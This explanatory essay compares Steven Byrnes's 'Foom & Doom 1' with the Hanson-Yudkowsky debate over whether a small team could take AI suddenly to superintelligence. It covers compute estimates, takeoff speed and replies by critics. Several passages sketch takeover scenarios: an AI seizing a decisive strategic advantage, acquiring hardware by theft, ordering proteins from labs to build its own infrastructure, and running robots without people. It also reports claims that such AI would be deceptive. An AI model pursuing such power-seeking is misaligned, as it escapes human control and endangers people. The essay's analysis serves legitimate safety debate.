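# Steven Byrnes's "Foom &amp; Doom 1" and the 2008 debate over a sudden AI takeoff

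## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, researches AI safety in Boston and focuses on the brain's algorithms. In June 2025 he published *Foom & Doom 1*, subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement", on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He argued that a small team with little computing power could take AI from unimpressive to far beyond human ability very suddenly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended much the same idea in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Most safety researchers, probably more than 95% by Byrnes's estimate, later came to expect AI to advance gradually through large language models (LLMs), which are trained first to predict text. The essay mentions Yudkowsky but not Hanson, so readers have to draw any comparison between Byrnes and Hanson themselves.

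*Takeoff* is the transition from AI of modest ability to AI far beyond humans. A takeoff is sharp if it takes months or less, gradual if it takes years, and localized if one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. *Foom* is the informal name for a very fast takeoff confined to one project. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can plan and carry out ambitious projects by itself, as people can. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) is AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI improving AI, with each improvement helping to make the next.

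### The posts, the debate and the book

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The two shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, where they argued in a long series of posts in late 2008, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. They debated again for ninety minutes on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the Jane Street debate and several later pieces.

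In a post of 18 November 2008, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about a scenario in which a single hand-written AI goes without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson gave that less than a 1% chance and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. Neither man argued that it was certain to happen, and Hanson said at Jane Street that somebody ought to be working on the possibility.

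The motion at the Jane Street debate was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. The audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, but the change was mostly a drop of twenty in the number of people taking a side.

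### Hanson's case

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 by describing an imaginary firm, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. The firm plans to improve the tools over many rounds, keep the main gains to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

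Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up the building of further tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was the best candidate there had been for an UberTool takeoff, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need a few key ideas plus "thousands of small insights" that accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He therefore asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should succeed where UberTool would not.

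Engelbart is a single case, and in that case people still did all the thinking. Yudkowsky based his reply on this point. Hanson had listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, including how much quality depends on a few crucial choices, how easily information leaks, and how many standards the competitors share. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

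Leaks were important to Hanson because he thought they explained why the gains from each major transition in history had spread more evenly than the last. When humans appeared, they displaced their rivals almost entirely because other species could neither copy them nor trade with them. Farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through their neighbors copying them and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh got some advantage from starting the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Hanson expected software firms to leak as well. A company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that departing employees will take its secrets with them, because new employees will bring secrets from other companies.

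Hanson also argued that a mind is powerful because of what it knows, so a machine that starts out knowing almost nothing begins far behind. He told the Jane Street audience that a new city in the desert would not outgrow New York just because it had a better street plan, since New York's strength lies in a great many people doing specific things. His evidence from AI was Eurisko, an elegant program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself, but whose growth eventually stopped. Lenat concluded that it knew too little, and went on to build Cyc, an enormous store of knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc had not taken off either, and Hanson conceded afterwards that it still did not learn fast. The two programs support neither side very well, because Eurisko had the architecture but too little knowledge, and Cyc lacked the ability to learn.

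Hanson thought machines would most likely get the contents of human heads through whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. He guessed in 2008 that this was two to six decades away and would arrive before hand-written AI. Emulation was also the case in which he came closest to accepting Yudkowsky's scenario. An emulation is useless if it is only almost right, but works as well as a person once it is right. If computing were cheap when a team first got it right, that team could make many very fast copies at once. Hanson thought this relatively unlikely, because he expected computing still to be expensive when the other technology needed for emulation was ready.

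### Yudkowsky's case

The title of Byrnes's essay comes from Yudkowsky's opening remarks in 2011. Yudkowsky said that "someone else", whom he did not name, had once called the scenario "a brain in a box in a basement" and that he had liked the words enough to steal them. In this scenario, a small team of programmers, much like those already trying to build AGI, hits on some deep new insights, combines them with published ones, goes down to its basement, and comes out with an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, which a LessWrong reader made from the recording, has the same account.

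Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He put the split between the two lines at about five million years ago, which he considered too recent for evolution to have built complex new machinery. The two species' brains have almost the same areas, though some are larger in humans. Yet chimpanzees take no part in the economy, and they don't outperform humans in any branch of science by knowing more about it. Yudkowsky took this to mean that a small change to the brain's architecture had let one species produce in hours the kind of content that natural selection had needed millions of years to accumulate. Hanson's analogy to cities did not cover the case of a newcomer that could build a New York that quickly.

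Hanson responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that humans gained culture. Language let them pass on insights and accumulate them, and culture does little for a species until it has enough support, after which it does a great deal. This would not require a large advance in brain design. He added that chimpanzees fail in human society partly because, like most animals, they will not take orders. Yudkowsky then asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, and Hanson replied that many laboratory jobs need little intelligence, which does not answer the question. His point about culture is much stronger. Humans and chimpanzees differ both in their brains and in what they inherit from their societies, and a single historical case cannot separate the two effects. Hanson also asked how many more steps of that size are left to find, even if the brain explains the difference. Yudkowsky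 thought one or two would be enough.

Yudkowsky also argued that what AI researchers needed to discover was small. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it junk by his account, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to specify the whole body as well as the brain. After reviewing what cognitive science did and did not yet understand, he guessed that AI needed about ten more insights on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand." He admitted that this estimate was closer to intuition than to measurement.

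Once the AI has those insights, content is no longer an obstacle, because it can read what people have already written. Yudkowsky also listed things it can do that no brain can: access all of its own code, run controlled experiments on its own ways of thinking, and add hardware whenever it can buy or steal some. A computer chip runs through about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires about two hundred times a second. If the AI thought even a million times faster than a person, it would experience a subjective year in 31 seconds.

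Yudkowsky thought one project would get all this first, and by a wide margin, because he expected a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans. The first team to cross it would have a mind it could keep improving, while everyone else's research would still depend on brains that nobody could upgrade. He also doubted that AI projects shared as much as Hanson supposed. They tended to write their own code and borrow little from each other, so he saw them more as separate species than as firms in one economy. Companies either published their research or kept it secret, and he could think of no industry in which a few rivals traded all their innovations among themselves and shut out everyone else. Hanson answered that firms try to keep secrets but mostly fail.

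Hanson and Yudkowsky's underlying disagreement was about method. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had tested on many cases of growth, and thought Yudkowsky was relying on untested concepts of his own. Yudkowsky distrusted extrapolating any trend past the point where its cause changes. Human engineers produced the steady gains in computer chips, so he saw no reason to expect the same rate once much faster minds replaced them. Hanson called the historical record he relied on a weak guide, and in 2008 he estimated the chance that its pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half.

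### What exactly they disputed

The debate conflated five questions that can have different answers: how fast a takeoff would be, how local it would be, how many insights it would need, how much hardware it would need, and whether self-improvement would drive it.

Hanson was the leading critic of "foom," but his view on speed was closer to Yudkowsky's than that suggests. He saw history as a series of growth modes, each far faster than the last: animal brains, then humans, farming and industry. He estimated that the next change of mode would take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. Yudkowsky declined to give growth rates, but he defended a scenario in which an AI could overtake the world within weeks. When a member of the Jane Street audience objected that thinking fast does not build factories, Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to predict how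 proteins fold could email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, have the proteins back in 72 hours, and start building its own infrastructure.

The real dispute was over locality, as Hanson said at Jane Street. Locality depends partly on speed, and both men accepted that a faster move from below human ability to above it favors a single winner, if other speeds are equal. Hanson added that the importance of a lead depends on how fast everyone else is moving, so a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. This reasoning can also count against his position. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a LessWrong discussion of the Jane Street event, one commenter noted that the United States tested a nuclear weapon four years before the Soviet Union did, and that a four-year lead in human-level AI would be very long.

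The number of missing insights largely determines how local a takeoff can be. If about ten are missing, a team that finds the last few in private may have something nobody else has. If thousands are missing, one team may hold thirty that its rivals lack while the rivals hold thirty that it lacks, and the advantages mostly cancel. Hanson based his high estimate on studies of innovation, such as the long record of small improvements to locomotives, while Yudkowsky based his low one on the genome and a survey of a young science. Neither kind of evidence directly measures how many insights are missing.

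Hanson and Yudkowsky said less about hardware. Yudkowsky had once calculated when computers would match the brain, but gave this up because he thought the computing power an AI needs depends on how well its designers understand intelligence. He pictured the first working prototype running on an ordinary two-gigahertz processor. Hanson observed that most successes in AI came when computing got cheap enough to apply more of it to old methods, and he expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to knowledge and computing resources. The basement in the 2011 phrase mainly suggested a small team working out of sight, while Byrnes uses the phrase as shorthand for very little computing power.

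Yudkowsky (2013) gave the fullest treatment of self-improvement in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report that starts from an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement each improvement produces, and explained the question with a nuclear pile, in which each neutron results in an average of *k* new neutrons. If *k* is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. In the first pile, in Chicago in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late; without them, *k* was 0.9946. Had *k* reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth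 of a second, so a small difference in returns or in delay separates a controllable reaction from a disaster.

The comparison gives three possible outcomes for AI. If *k* is below 1, progress fizzles. Suppose work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*), and the AI puts that improvement into its next attempt, which yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. For *w* = 1,000, with natural logarithms, the successive results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so reinvestment adds almost nothing. If *k* is slightly above 1, there is combustion, in which AIs gradually speed up a world economy that already compounds, and no single AI contributes more than a very small share of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If prompt *k* is well above 1, there is an explosion, because the AI can rewrite its software or take over more computers without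 waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence for an intelligence explosion. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so returns on work spent improving brains do not seem to have collapsed. But natural selection did that work. No early human redesigned a brain and then used it to design the next, and the argument needs to establish how strong that feedback loop would be. Yudkowsky himself presented the returns as an open problem.

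Hanson's objection applied whatever the value of *k*. He said in 2011 that self-improving software already existed but improved itself badly. If it got steadily better at this everywhere, he argued, no single team would gain much of a lead. A large lead would require an insight that made one team's software vastly better at self-improvement than everyone else's. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that the takeoff will be sharp and local, but does not think it requires recursive self-improvement.

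## Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff by a small team

Byrnes expects ASI to come from *brain-like AGI*, his name for a future AI that learns by the same algorithmic principles as the human brain. It would be a new *paradigm*, meaning a basic type of learning algorithm together with the way people train it. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* has five steps, and he supports some of them much better than others:

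1. There is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a compact learning algorithm, not yet discovered, that explains human ability. Byrnes argues for this.
2. LLMs lack this core and will never become ASI. Byrnes asserts this and declines to argue for it.
3. An AI with the core needs very little computing power, about one gaming graphics card, even for training. Byrnes asserts this in the essay but had argued for it in 2023.
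4. Once the new paradigm does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research separate it from ASI. Byrnes argues for the claim at length, but the number is a guess.
5. The new paradigm therefore goes from seemingly irrelevant to ASI in zero to two years. This follows mainly from step 4, with help from step 3.

### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes sets a high bar for AGI. The AI of 2025 could not take a company from a business plan to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Groups of people do such things without help from any smarter being, so some algorithm can do them. He thinks most of this ability comes from the cortex, the brain's layered outer part.

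The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. He adds, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, that the genome that specifies the brain is small and that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans, with a single unmodified brain design, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah.

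He gives more of the neuroscience in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, a post he last revised in January 2026. He hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, is useless until it has learned something, while the brainstem and hypothalamus work from birth. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who claimed in 2023 that the cortex does not control a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. He also notes that the three-layered regions of the cortex change gradually into the six-layered ones. One algorithm with different settings could vary like that, whereas two unrelated algorithms would have no useful forms in between.

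Only some of this supports simplicity. By Byrnes's definition, a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms would still learn from scratch, so the evidence from newborns cannot show that there is one compact algorithm. He also needs *cortical uniformity*, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs a roughly similar algorithm, to support that claim. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the idea as popular in neuroscience. Byrnes feels strongly that it is basically right, but acknowledges that opinions differ and does not argue for it in detail.

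Nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories contradict one another, and their simulations have no practical use. Byrnes reasons that programmers could turn a correct and complete theory into software that does everything the cortex does, so there must be an algorithm left to find. Finding it would not require understanding the whole brain, which he calls a far harder task in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*. For example, the brain contains instructions for which muscles to contract to vomit, which an AGI doesn't need.

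Byrnes thinks nobody will need to adapt this algorithm to each new industry. He compares it to the human brain. The world has eight billion copies of basically one brain design, and a person who wants to take up industrial design just figures it out with the brain they already have. Many economists, by contrast, assume that people will have to adapt AI to each industry, and many LLM researchers assume that AI will eventually do the adapting.

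Byrnes considers the objection that if such an algorithm existed, someone might already have found it. He associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a gradual takeoff. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier, but he lists exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved when he wrote in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, and suggests that a proof can be hard to find yet look elegant afterwards.

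### What language models lack

Byrnes's definition of LLMs includes models that handle images, use tools and get further training after learning to predict text. He believes that none of these additions will take them to ASI, and he wrote in 2025 that it would become clear quite soon whether he was right. He thinks LLM developers compensate for the missing core with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which presents his revised series, repeats that LLMs are not AGI and that a focus on "book smarts" hides large gaps in long-term planning and execution.

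The rest of the argument doesn't require all of step 2 to be true. It would still hold if LLMs discovered the new paradigm themselves, because Byrnes is concerned with what happens after the discovery. But it would lose most of its importance if LLMs became ASI first, a possibility he still thinks people should prepare for.

### How much computing power

Byrnes argues for step 3 in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where he treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what AGI needs. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. Byrnes counts each signal as one arithmetic operation, the low end of the 1 to 100 range in a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, so a brain performs at most about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of the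 time, performs 8.3 × 10¹³.

Byrnes suspects that AGI needs far less than this, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he doesn't justify that number. He reasons that programmers would write the brain's algorithm directly for a chip, without simulating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but takes vastly longer if it simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Likewise, a near-perfect software copy of the Super Nintendo, a game console that ran at 3 megahertz, struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, while rougher copies had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI at human speed and with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann.

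Training an AI normally takes far more computation than running it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, has suggested that training might take several hundred million times as much as running it for a year. Byrnes thinks the ratio is much smaller for brains, since bringing up a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. If brain-like AGI has a similar ratio, anyone who can afford to run it can also afford to train it.

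The 2023 estimate has some weak points. It applies three years after the method for building AGI becomes widely known, which is longer than the whole takeoff in step 5. Byrnes now responds that he expects researchers to make the algorithm efficient early, while it still looks irrelevant. In 2024 he also raised his limit on what an adult brain stores from 10 to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. A hundred gigabytes would not fit in a gaming card's own memory, but Byrnes kept his overall estimate. The doubt he considered most likely to prove right was that researchers would miss some principle that makes brains efficient and compensate with brute force.

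In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes puts the training requirement at a thousandth of what developers used for LLMs in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, which probably did most of its training that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Byrnes expects training to take "maybe a couple weeks" on something like ten H100s (Nvidia data-center chips), or perhaps many months on a single gaming card. These figures can be checked against the speed of the chips. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes the researcher Jacob Cannell, who gives a figure of up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second for chips of about 2022, the year of the H100. A reader's comment on the same post puts the top speed of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, but only for dense matrix multiplication, in which the chip works through full grids of numbers.

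| Hardware, fully used | Operations per second | Time for 2 × 10²² operations | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten H100s | 10¹⁶ | 23 days | a couple of weeks |
| One RTX 4090, Byrnes's figure | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 7.6 years | many months |
| One RTX 4090, the reader's top speed | 10¹⁵ | about 8 months | many months |

The estimate for ten H100s is close, though real training runs never use their chips fully. The estimate for a single card holds only if the card runs at its top speed. The same reader objected that a card may never reach that speed on the brain's operations, because they are sparse, with most connections inactive at any moment. This matters little to the larger argument, since ten H100s are still cheap, widely available and almost impossible for a government to track.

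### From unimpressive to superintelligent

In step 4, Byrnes starts counting when a paradigm becomes clearly relevant to AGI, for example because people use it widely for intellectual work or many believe it will lead to AGI very soon. LLMs are well past that point. A new paradigm will struggle to attract attention or money until it does things LLMs cannot. Byrnes thinks getting that far is most of the work, so he is not claiming in step 4 that brain-like AGI will be easy to invent.

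LLMs became useful early because they learn by imitation, producing the words they have seen people write in similar contexts. This quickly gives them a great deal of human ability, but Byrnes thinks it then limits them to existing human knowledge. Brain-like AGI would not have this shortcut to human ability. A person who hears a baffling remark says "huh?" and does not start repeating it in similar situations. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as with Nicaraguan Sign Language, while an LLM trained on no grammatical language would not produce any.

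Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it from there to far above any human took very little more. Byrnes expects the same pattern with brain-like AGI because he thinks the obstacles to impressing people are the same as the obstacles to ASI. An AI that cannot use language or do original intellectual work, for example, will do neither. By the time an AI does impress people, he argues, its developers will have solved the hard problems and will mostly need more training time. The comparison is imperfect because a scientist, unlike a chess program, needs outside data to practice.

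Byrnes also sees nothing special about the human level of intelligence. Under the heading "plenty of room at the top", he lists ways to improve on a human brain: more neurons, higher speed, more curiosity and less interest in status, and more of whatever separates geniuses from everyone else. An AI could also make copies of itself and merge what the copies learned.

Someone who shares Christiano's view could reply that developers will use these advantages early, to compensate for a weak algorithm. Size and speed would then help the AI reach human level, and would not be left over for a sudden jump afterwards. Byrnes answers that if takeoff is gradual, something must let the new paradigm do impressive things but still keep it from ASI after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He cannot think of anything that fits. He argues that researchers who got stuck on a detail could look it up in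 some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would make sense once the basic principles were clear. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that the long series of efficiency gains in LLMs is no guide to how brain-like AGI would progress, because those gains come from LLMs' reliance on data and computing power, which brain-like AGI would not share.

The challenge is fair, but Byrnes's inability to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that there is none. His starting point also rises as LLMs improve, because a new paradigm has to outdo them before it counts as impressive. That shortens the remaining distance to ASI and makes step 4 easier to defend. But the ASI would then arrive in a world that already had very capable AI, which makes it less plausible that the world would be as unprepared as Byrnes expects.

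Byrnes contrasts his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years with "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which LLMs take over AI research. By his account, "AI 2027" puts the same gap at millions of person-years. A reply on *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* suggests how both estimates could be right. Improving LLMs by blind trial and error might take that much work, because extra intelligence helps less and less with it, while an AI able to switch to a better paradigm would need far less time.

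### Two years at most, without self-improvement

Byrnes's upper limit for the takeoff is two years, in which a team of fifteen does 30 person-years of work. At the lower limit, a single training run passes both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. Developers could choose to go slower, but only if one group was far ahead, kept its algorithms secret and used its lead for testing, and Byrnes thinks that would add months at best.

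The resulting ASI would still have things to learn. Byrnes asks readers to picture a million telepathic, sped-up and scaled-up copies of von Neumann who might never have heard of cryptocurrency, but who would understand it better than any human expert after a day of study. Byrnes does not discuss Hanson's argument that a mind's power lies in what it knows, but this picture implies a reply, which is that an ASI could start with the ability to learn and quickly gain the knowledge.

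To explain why this takeoff does not depend on AI improving itself, Byrnes uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. The formula is qualitative, since neither quantity has a unit, but it shows two ways progress can become fast. In "AI 2027" recalcitrance is high and rising, but effort rises even faster. Doing a million person-years of research in one year takes the equivalent of a million researchers, who in practice would have to be AIs, so that scenario needs AI that improves AI. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once the right paradigm appears, so a small human team could then complete the remaining research without any increase in effort.

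Byrnes differs here from Yudkowsky, who put a lot of weight on AI becoming an excellent AI researcher. Byrnes agrees that this could happen and would shorten the takeoff a little. But he thinks an AI's research skill would come from a general competence that carries over to every other field, so by the time it could redesign itself well, it would already have passed the stage people argue about.

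### What Byrnes concludes about policy and safety

If training takes this little compute, tens of thousands of people and organizations around the world could build ASI once the method is known. Monitoring every large data center would do little to stop them, because they wouldn't need one. Byrnes sees even less hope of regulating the research leading to the method, since people do it by experimenting with small models and publishing the results online. He thinks some measures would help slightly, such as a public assurance that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

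He also worries that campaigns against LLMs help the people he considers most dangerous, the researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful. These researchers can present themselves as allies of the campaigners, and he says almost all of them already describe their work in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability" or "robustness". A volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, replied under *Foom & Doom 1* that the group objects to work that increases AI capabilities under any paradigm. The volunteer wanted such work to be illegal without a robust safety case, but agreed that restricting research is much harder than regulating the biggest companies.

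Byrnes expects little or no use of the new AI before it becomes ASI, even inside the organization that builds it. Because training costs little, the organization is not under pressure to earn money quickly, and its engineers would do better to spend their time on obvious improvements to the AI than on preparing a product for customers. The public would therefore get almost no warning. Byrnes also expects no time to use the new AI for safety work, since he thinks any version able to do useful alignment research could invent ASI much more easily.

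The first ASI would probably have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals if it chose to. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could prevent this by using up the world's "free energy", the unexploited opportunities to gain power, such as poorly secured computers and untapped profits. Byrnes replies that the amount of free energy depends on who is looking for it. After mediocre AGIs had spent five years using up these opportunities, plenty would remain for a million John von Neumanns. Adding more stages between today's AI and ASI would not help unless the steps were far smaller than he thinks plausible. Even an AI that secured every data center and then deleted itself would have had a decisive strategic advantage before doing so.

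An AI that still needed people to run power stations and chip factories would have a reason to keep them alive, and one reader argued that the electricity grid would fail within days or weeks without people. Byrnes described a single AI with a chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots, which would collect more parts and slowly rebuild industry. The reader agreed that this could work if the AI did not depend on the grid. The scenario relies on step 3, since Byrnes says it would fail if each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips to control it.

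In the sequel, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that without a conceptual breakthrough this kind of AI would be deceptive and indifferent to whether people live or die. He therefore wants researchers to work on alignment and safe test procedures now, while the new paradigm still looks irrelevant. In 2025 he estimated that the paradigm would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. To support the early end of that range, he pointed out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Given the state of the research, he doubted that it would take less than five years, but he did not rule it out. He thinks that even a 25-year wait would justify urgent planning.

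## The case that a new kind of AI would still arrive gradually

Even if Byrnes is right that ASI needs a new paradigm, the takeoff could still be gradual if the first AIs of the new kind were weak, expensive or both. Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for expecting this in "Takeoff Speeds" (2018). He expected AI that greatly speeds up the world economy to come before AI that transforms it almost overnight, because people usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. He also made a testable prediction that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

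Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, roughly six times as fast as the world economy grows now. A gradual takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore still be dramatic and obvious. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects no such growth before ASI arrives.

The test alone can't settle the question, because it measures the whole economy and not one paradigm. If LLMs doubled world output in four years and brain-like AGI then went from obscurity to ASI in a month, Christiano's prediction would come true, and so would most of Byrnes's. To show that Byrnes is wrong even if his assumption is right, critics need reasons to think the new paradigm would take years to get from its first impressive results to ASI.

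### Ryan Greenblatt's reply

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt offered such reasons in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects researchers to have an inefficient version of the new algorithm well before an efficient one. Companies already own huge clusters of chips, so the inefficient version would first become useful on those clusters. He expects someone to use a big cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train an ASI on a gaming card.

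Byrnes challenged his critics to name a bottleneck, and Greenblatt named efficiency. An early system might need a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a while. A comment in the same thread puts a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. A thousand times as much would cost about $200 million, which a large AI company can afford but a team in a basement can't. Byrnes expects the efficiency work to come early and says some researchers are already doing it. Greenblatt thinks an early solution is possible but unlikely.

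Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new paradigm with the old one, since he thinks basically any paradigm can use imitation learning. Early brain-like systems would then become useful sooner, at a lower level of ability, which would make the takeoff more gradual. Byrnes replied that a person with a module in their head that made them reflexively repeat what others say in the same situation would probably learn less. He added that a hybrid would probably be no better than an LLM, and that his claim covers only what happens once an AI does things LLMs can't. Greenblatt answered that LLMs do more than repeat, since training on random code from GitHub makes them better in many other contexts. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because Byrnes's example rules out only the crudest way of combining the two paradigms.

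Byrnes and Greenblatt also draw different lessons from Go. Byrnes had used AlphaZero to argue that going past human level takes little extra work. Greenblatt pointed out that chess and Go programs took many years to get through the human range. To estimate how much extra computing that climb requires, he measured skill in standard deviations among 100,000 to a million human players. On this scale a skilled player is perhaps 2 above the median, the best human about 4.5, and a strongly superhuman program 7.5. He estimated that AlphaZero gains 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing. The higher figure comes from its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which went from about the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, though he warned that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast.

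Going from 2 to 7.5 means gaining 5.5 standard deviations. If each tenfold increase in computing adds 4 standard deviations, this takes 10^(5.5/4), or about 24 times as much computing. If each adds 2, it takes about 560 times as much. Greenblatt gave a range of 30 to 300 times, somewhat narrower than his assumptions imply. For AI around the level of top humans, he expected only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the full 5.5 would take about 40,000 times as much computing. If the rate applied only above the best human, the last 3 standard deviations would take about 300 times as much.

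These factors slow a takeoff only if developers have little spare computing power. A team whose AI reached the level of a skilled human on ten H100s could rent 5,600 of them and keep improving it. But a company that had needed its whole cluster to reach that level would have to wait for better algorithms or more chips. The Go calculation therefore supports a gradual takeoff only if Greenblatt's other claim is also true, that the new paradigm will first work at enormous scale.

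In a separate comment, Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would take a system from unimpressive to ASI in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group had built powerful AI. He assumed that rivals were not deliberately holding back. This event is much narrower than what Byrnes predicts. A three-month takeoff on ten H100s would fit Byrnes's range of zero to two years but would be too slow to count towards Greenblatt's 3%.

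Greenblatt thought a sudden large jump in capability from any source was more likely. He defined such a jump as at least two years' worth of overall AI progress, perhaps equivalent to 400 times more computing. He gave it about a 10% chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research and about a 20% chance of happening before extremely powerful ASI. He said that people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility somewhat. He also thought it possible, though unlikely, that returns would rise to between 4 and 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase once AI reached human level. AI would then pass through the human range in months, or maybe weeks.

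He mainly expected a takeoff lasting six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade, and he said this did not depend much on LLMs being the route to AGI. His range includes Byrnes's upper limit of two years. They disagree more about how much computing a takeoff needs, and therefore who could carry it out, than about how long it would last.

### Other readers' reactions

Another argument for a gradual takeoff starts from evolution. Natural selection works by small steps and keeps what helps, so one reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that were each useful alone. If there are twenty, researchers might find a few, build an AGI that is incredibly expensive or only as capable as an unskilled person, and then need a long time to find the rest. This is compatible with a simple core, since the genome has plenty of room for twenty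 innovations. Neither the reader nor Byrnes makes the comparison, but twenty is far closer to Yudkowsky's ten missing insights in the 2008 debate than to Hanson's thousands, so takeoff could be gradual even if the list of innovations is fairly short.

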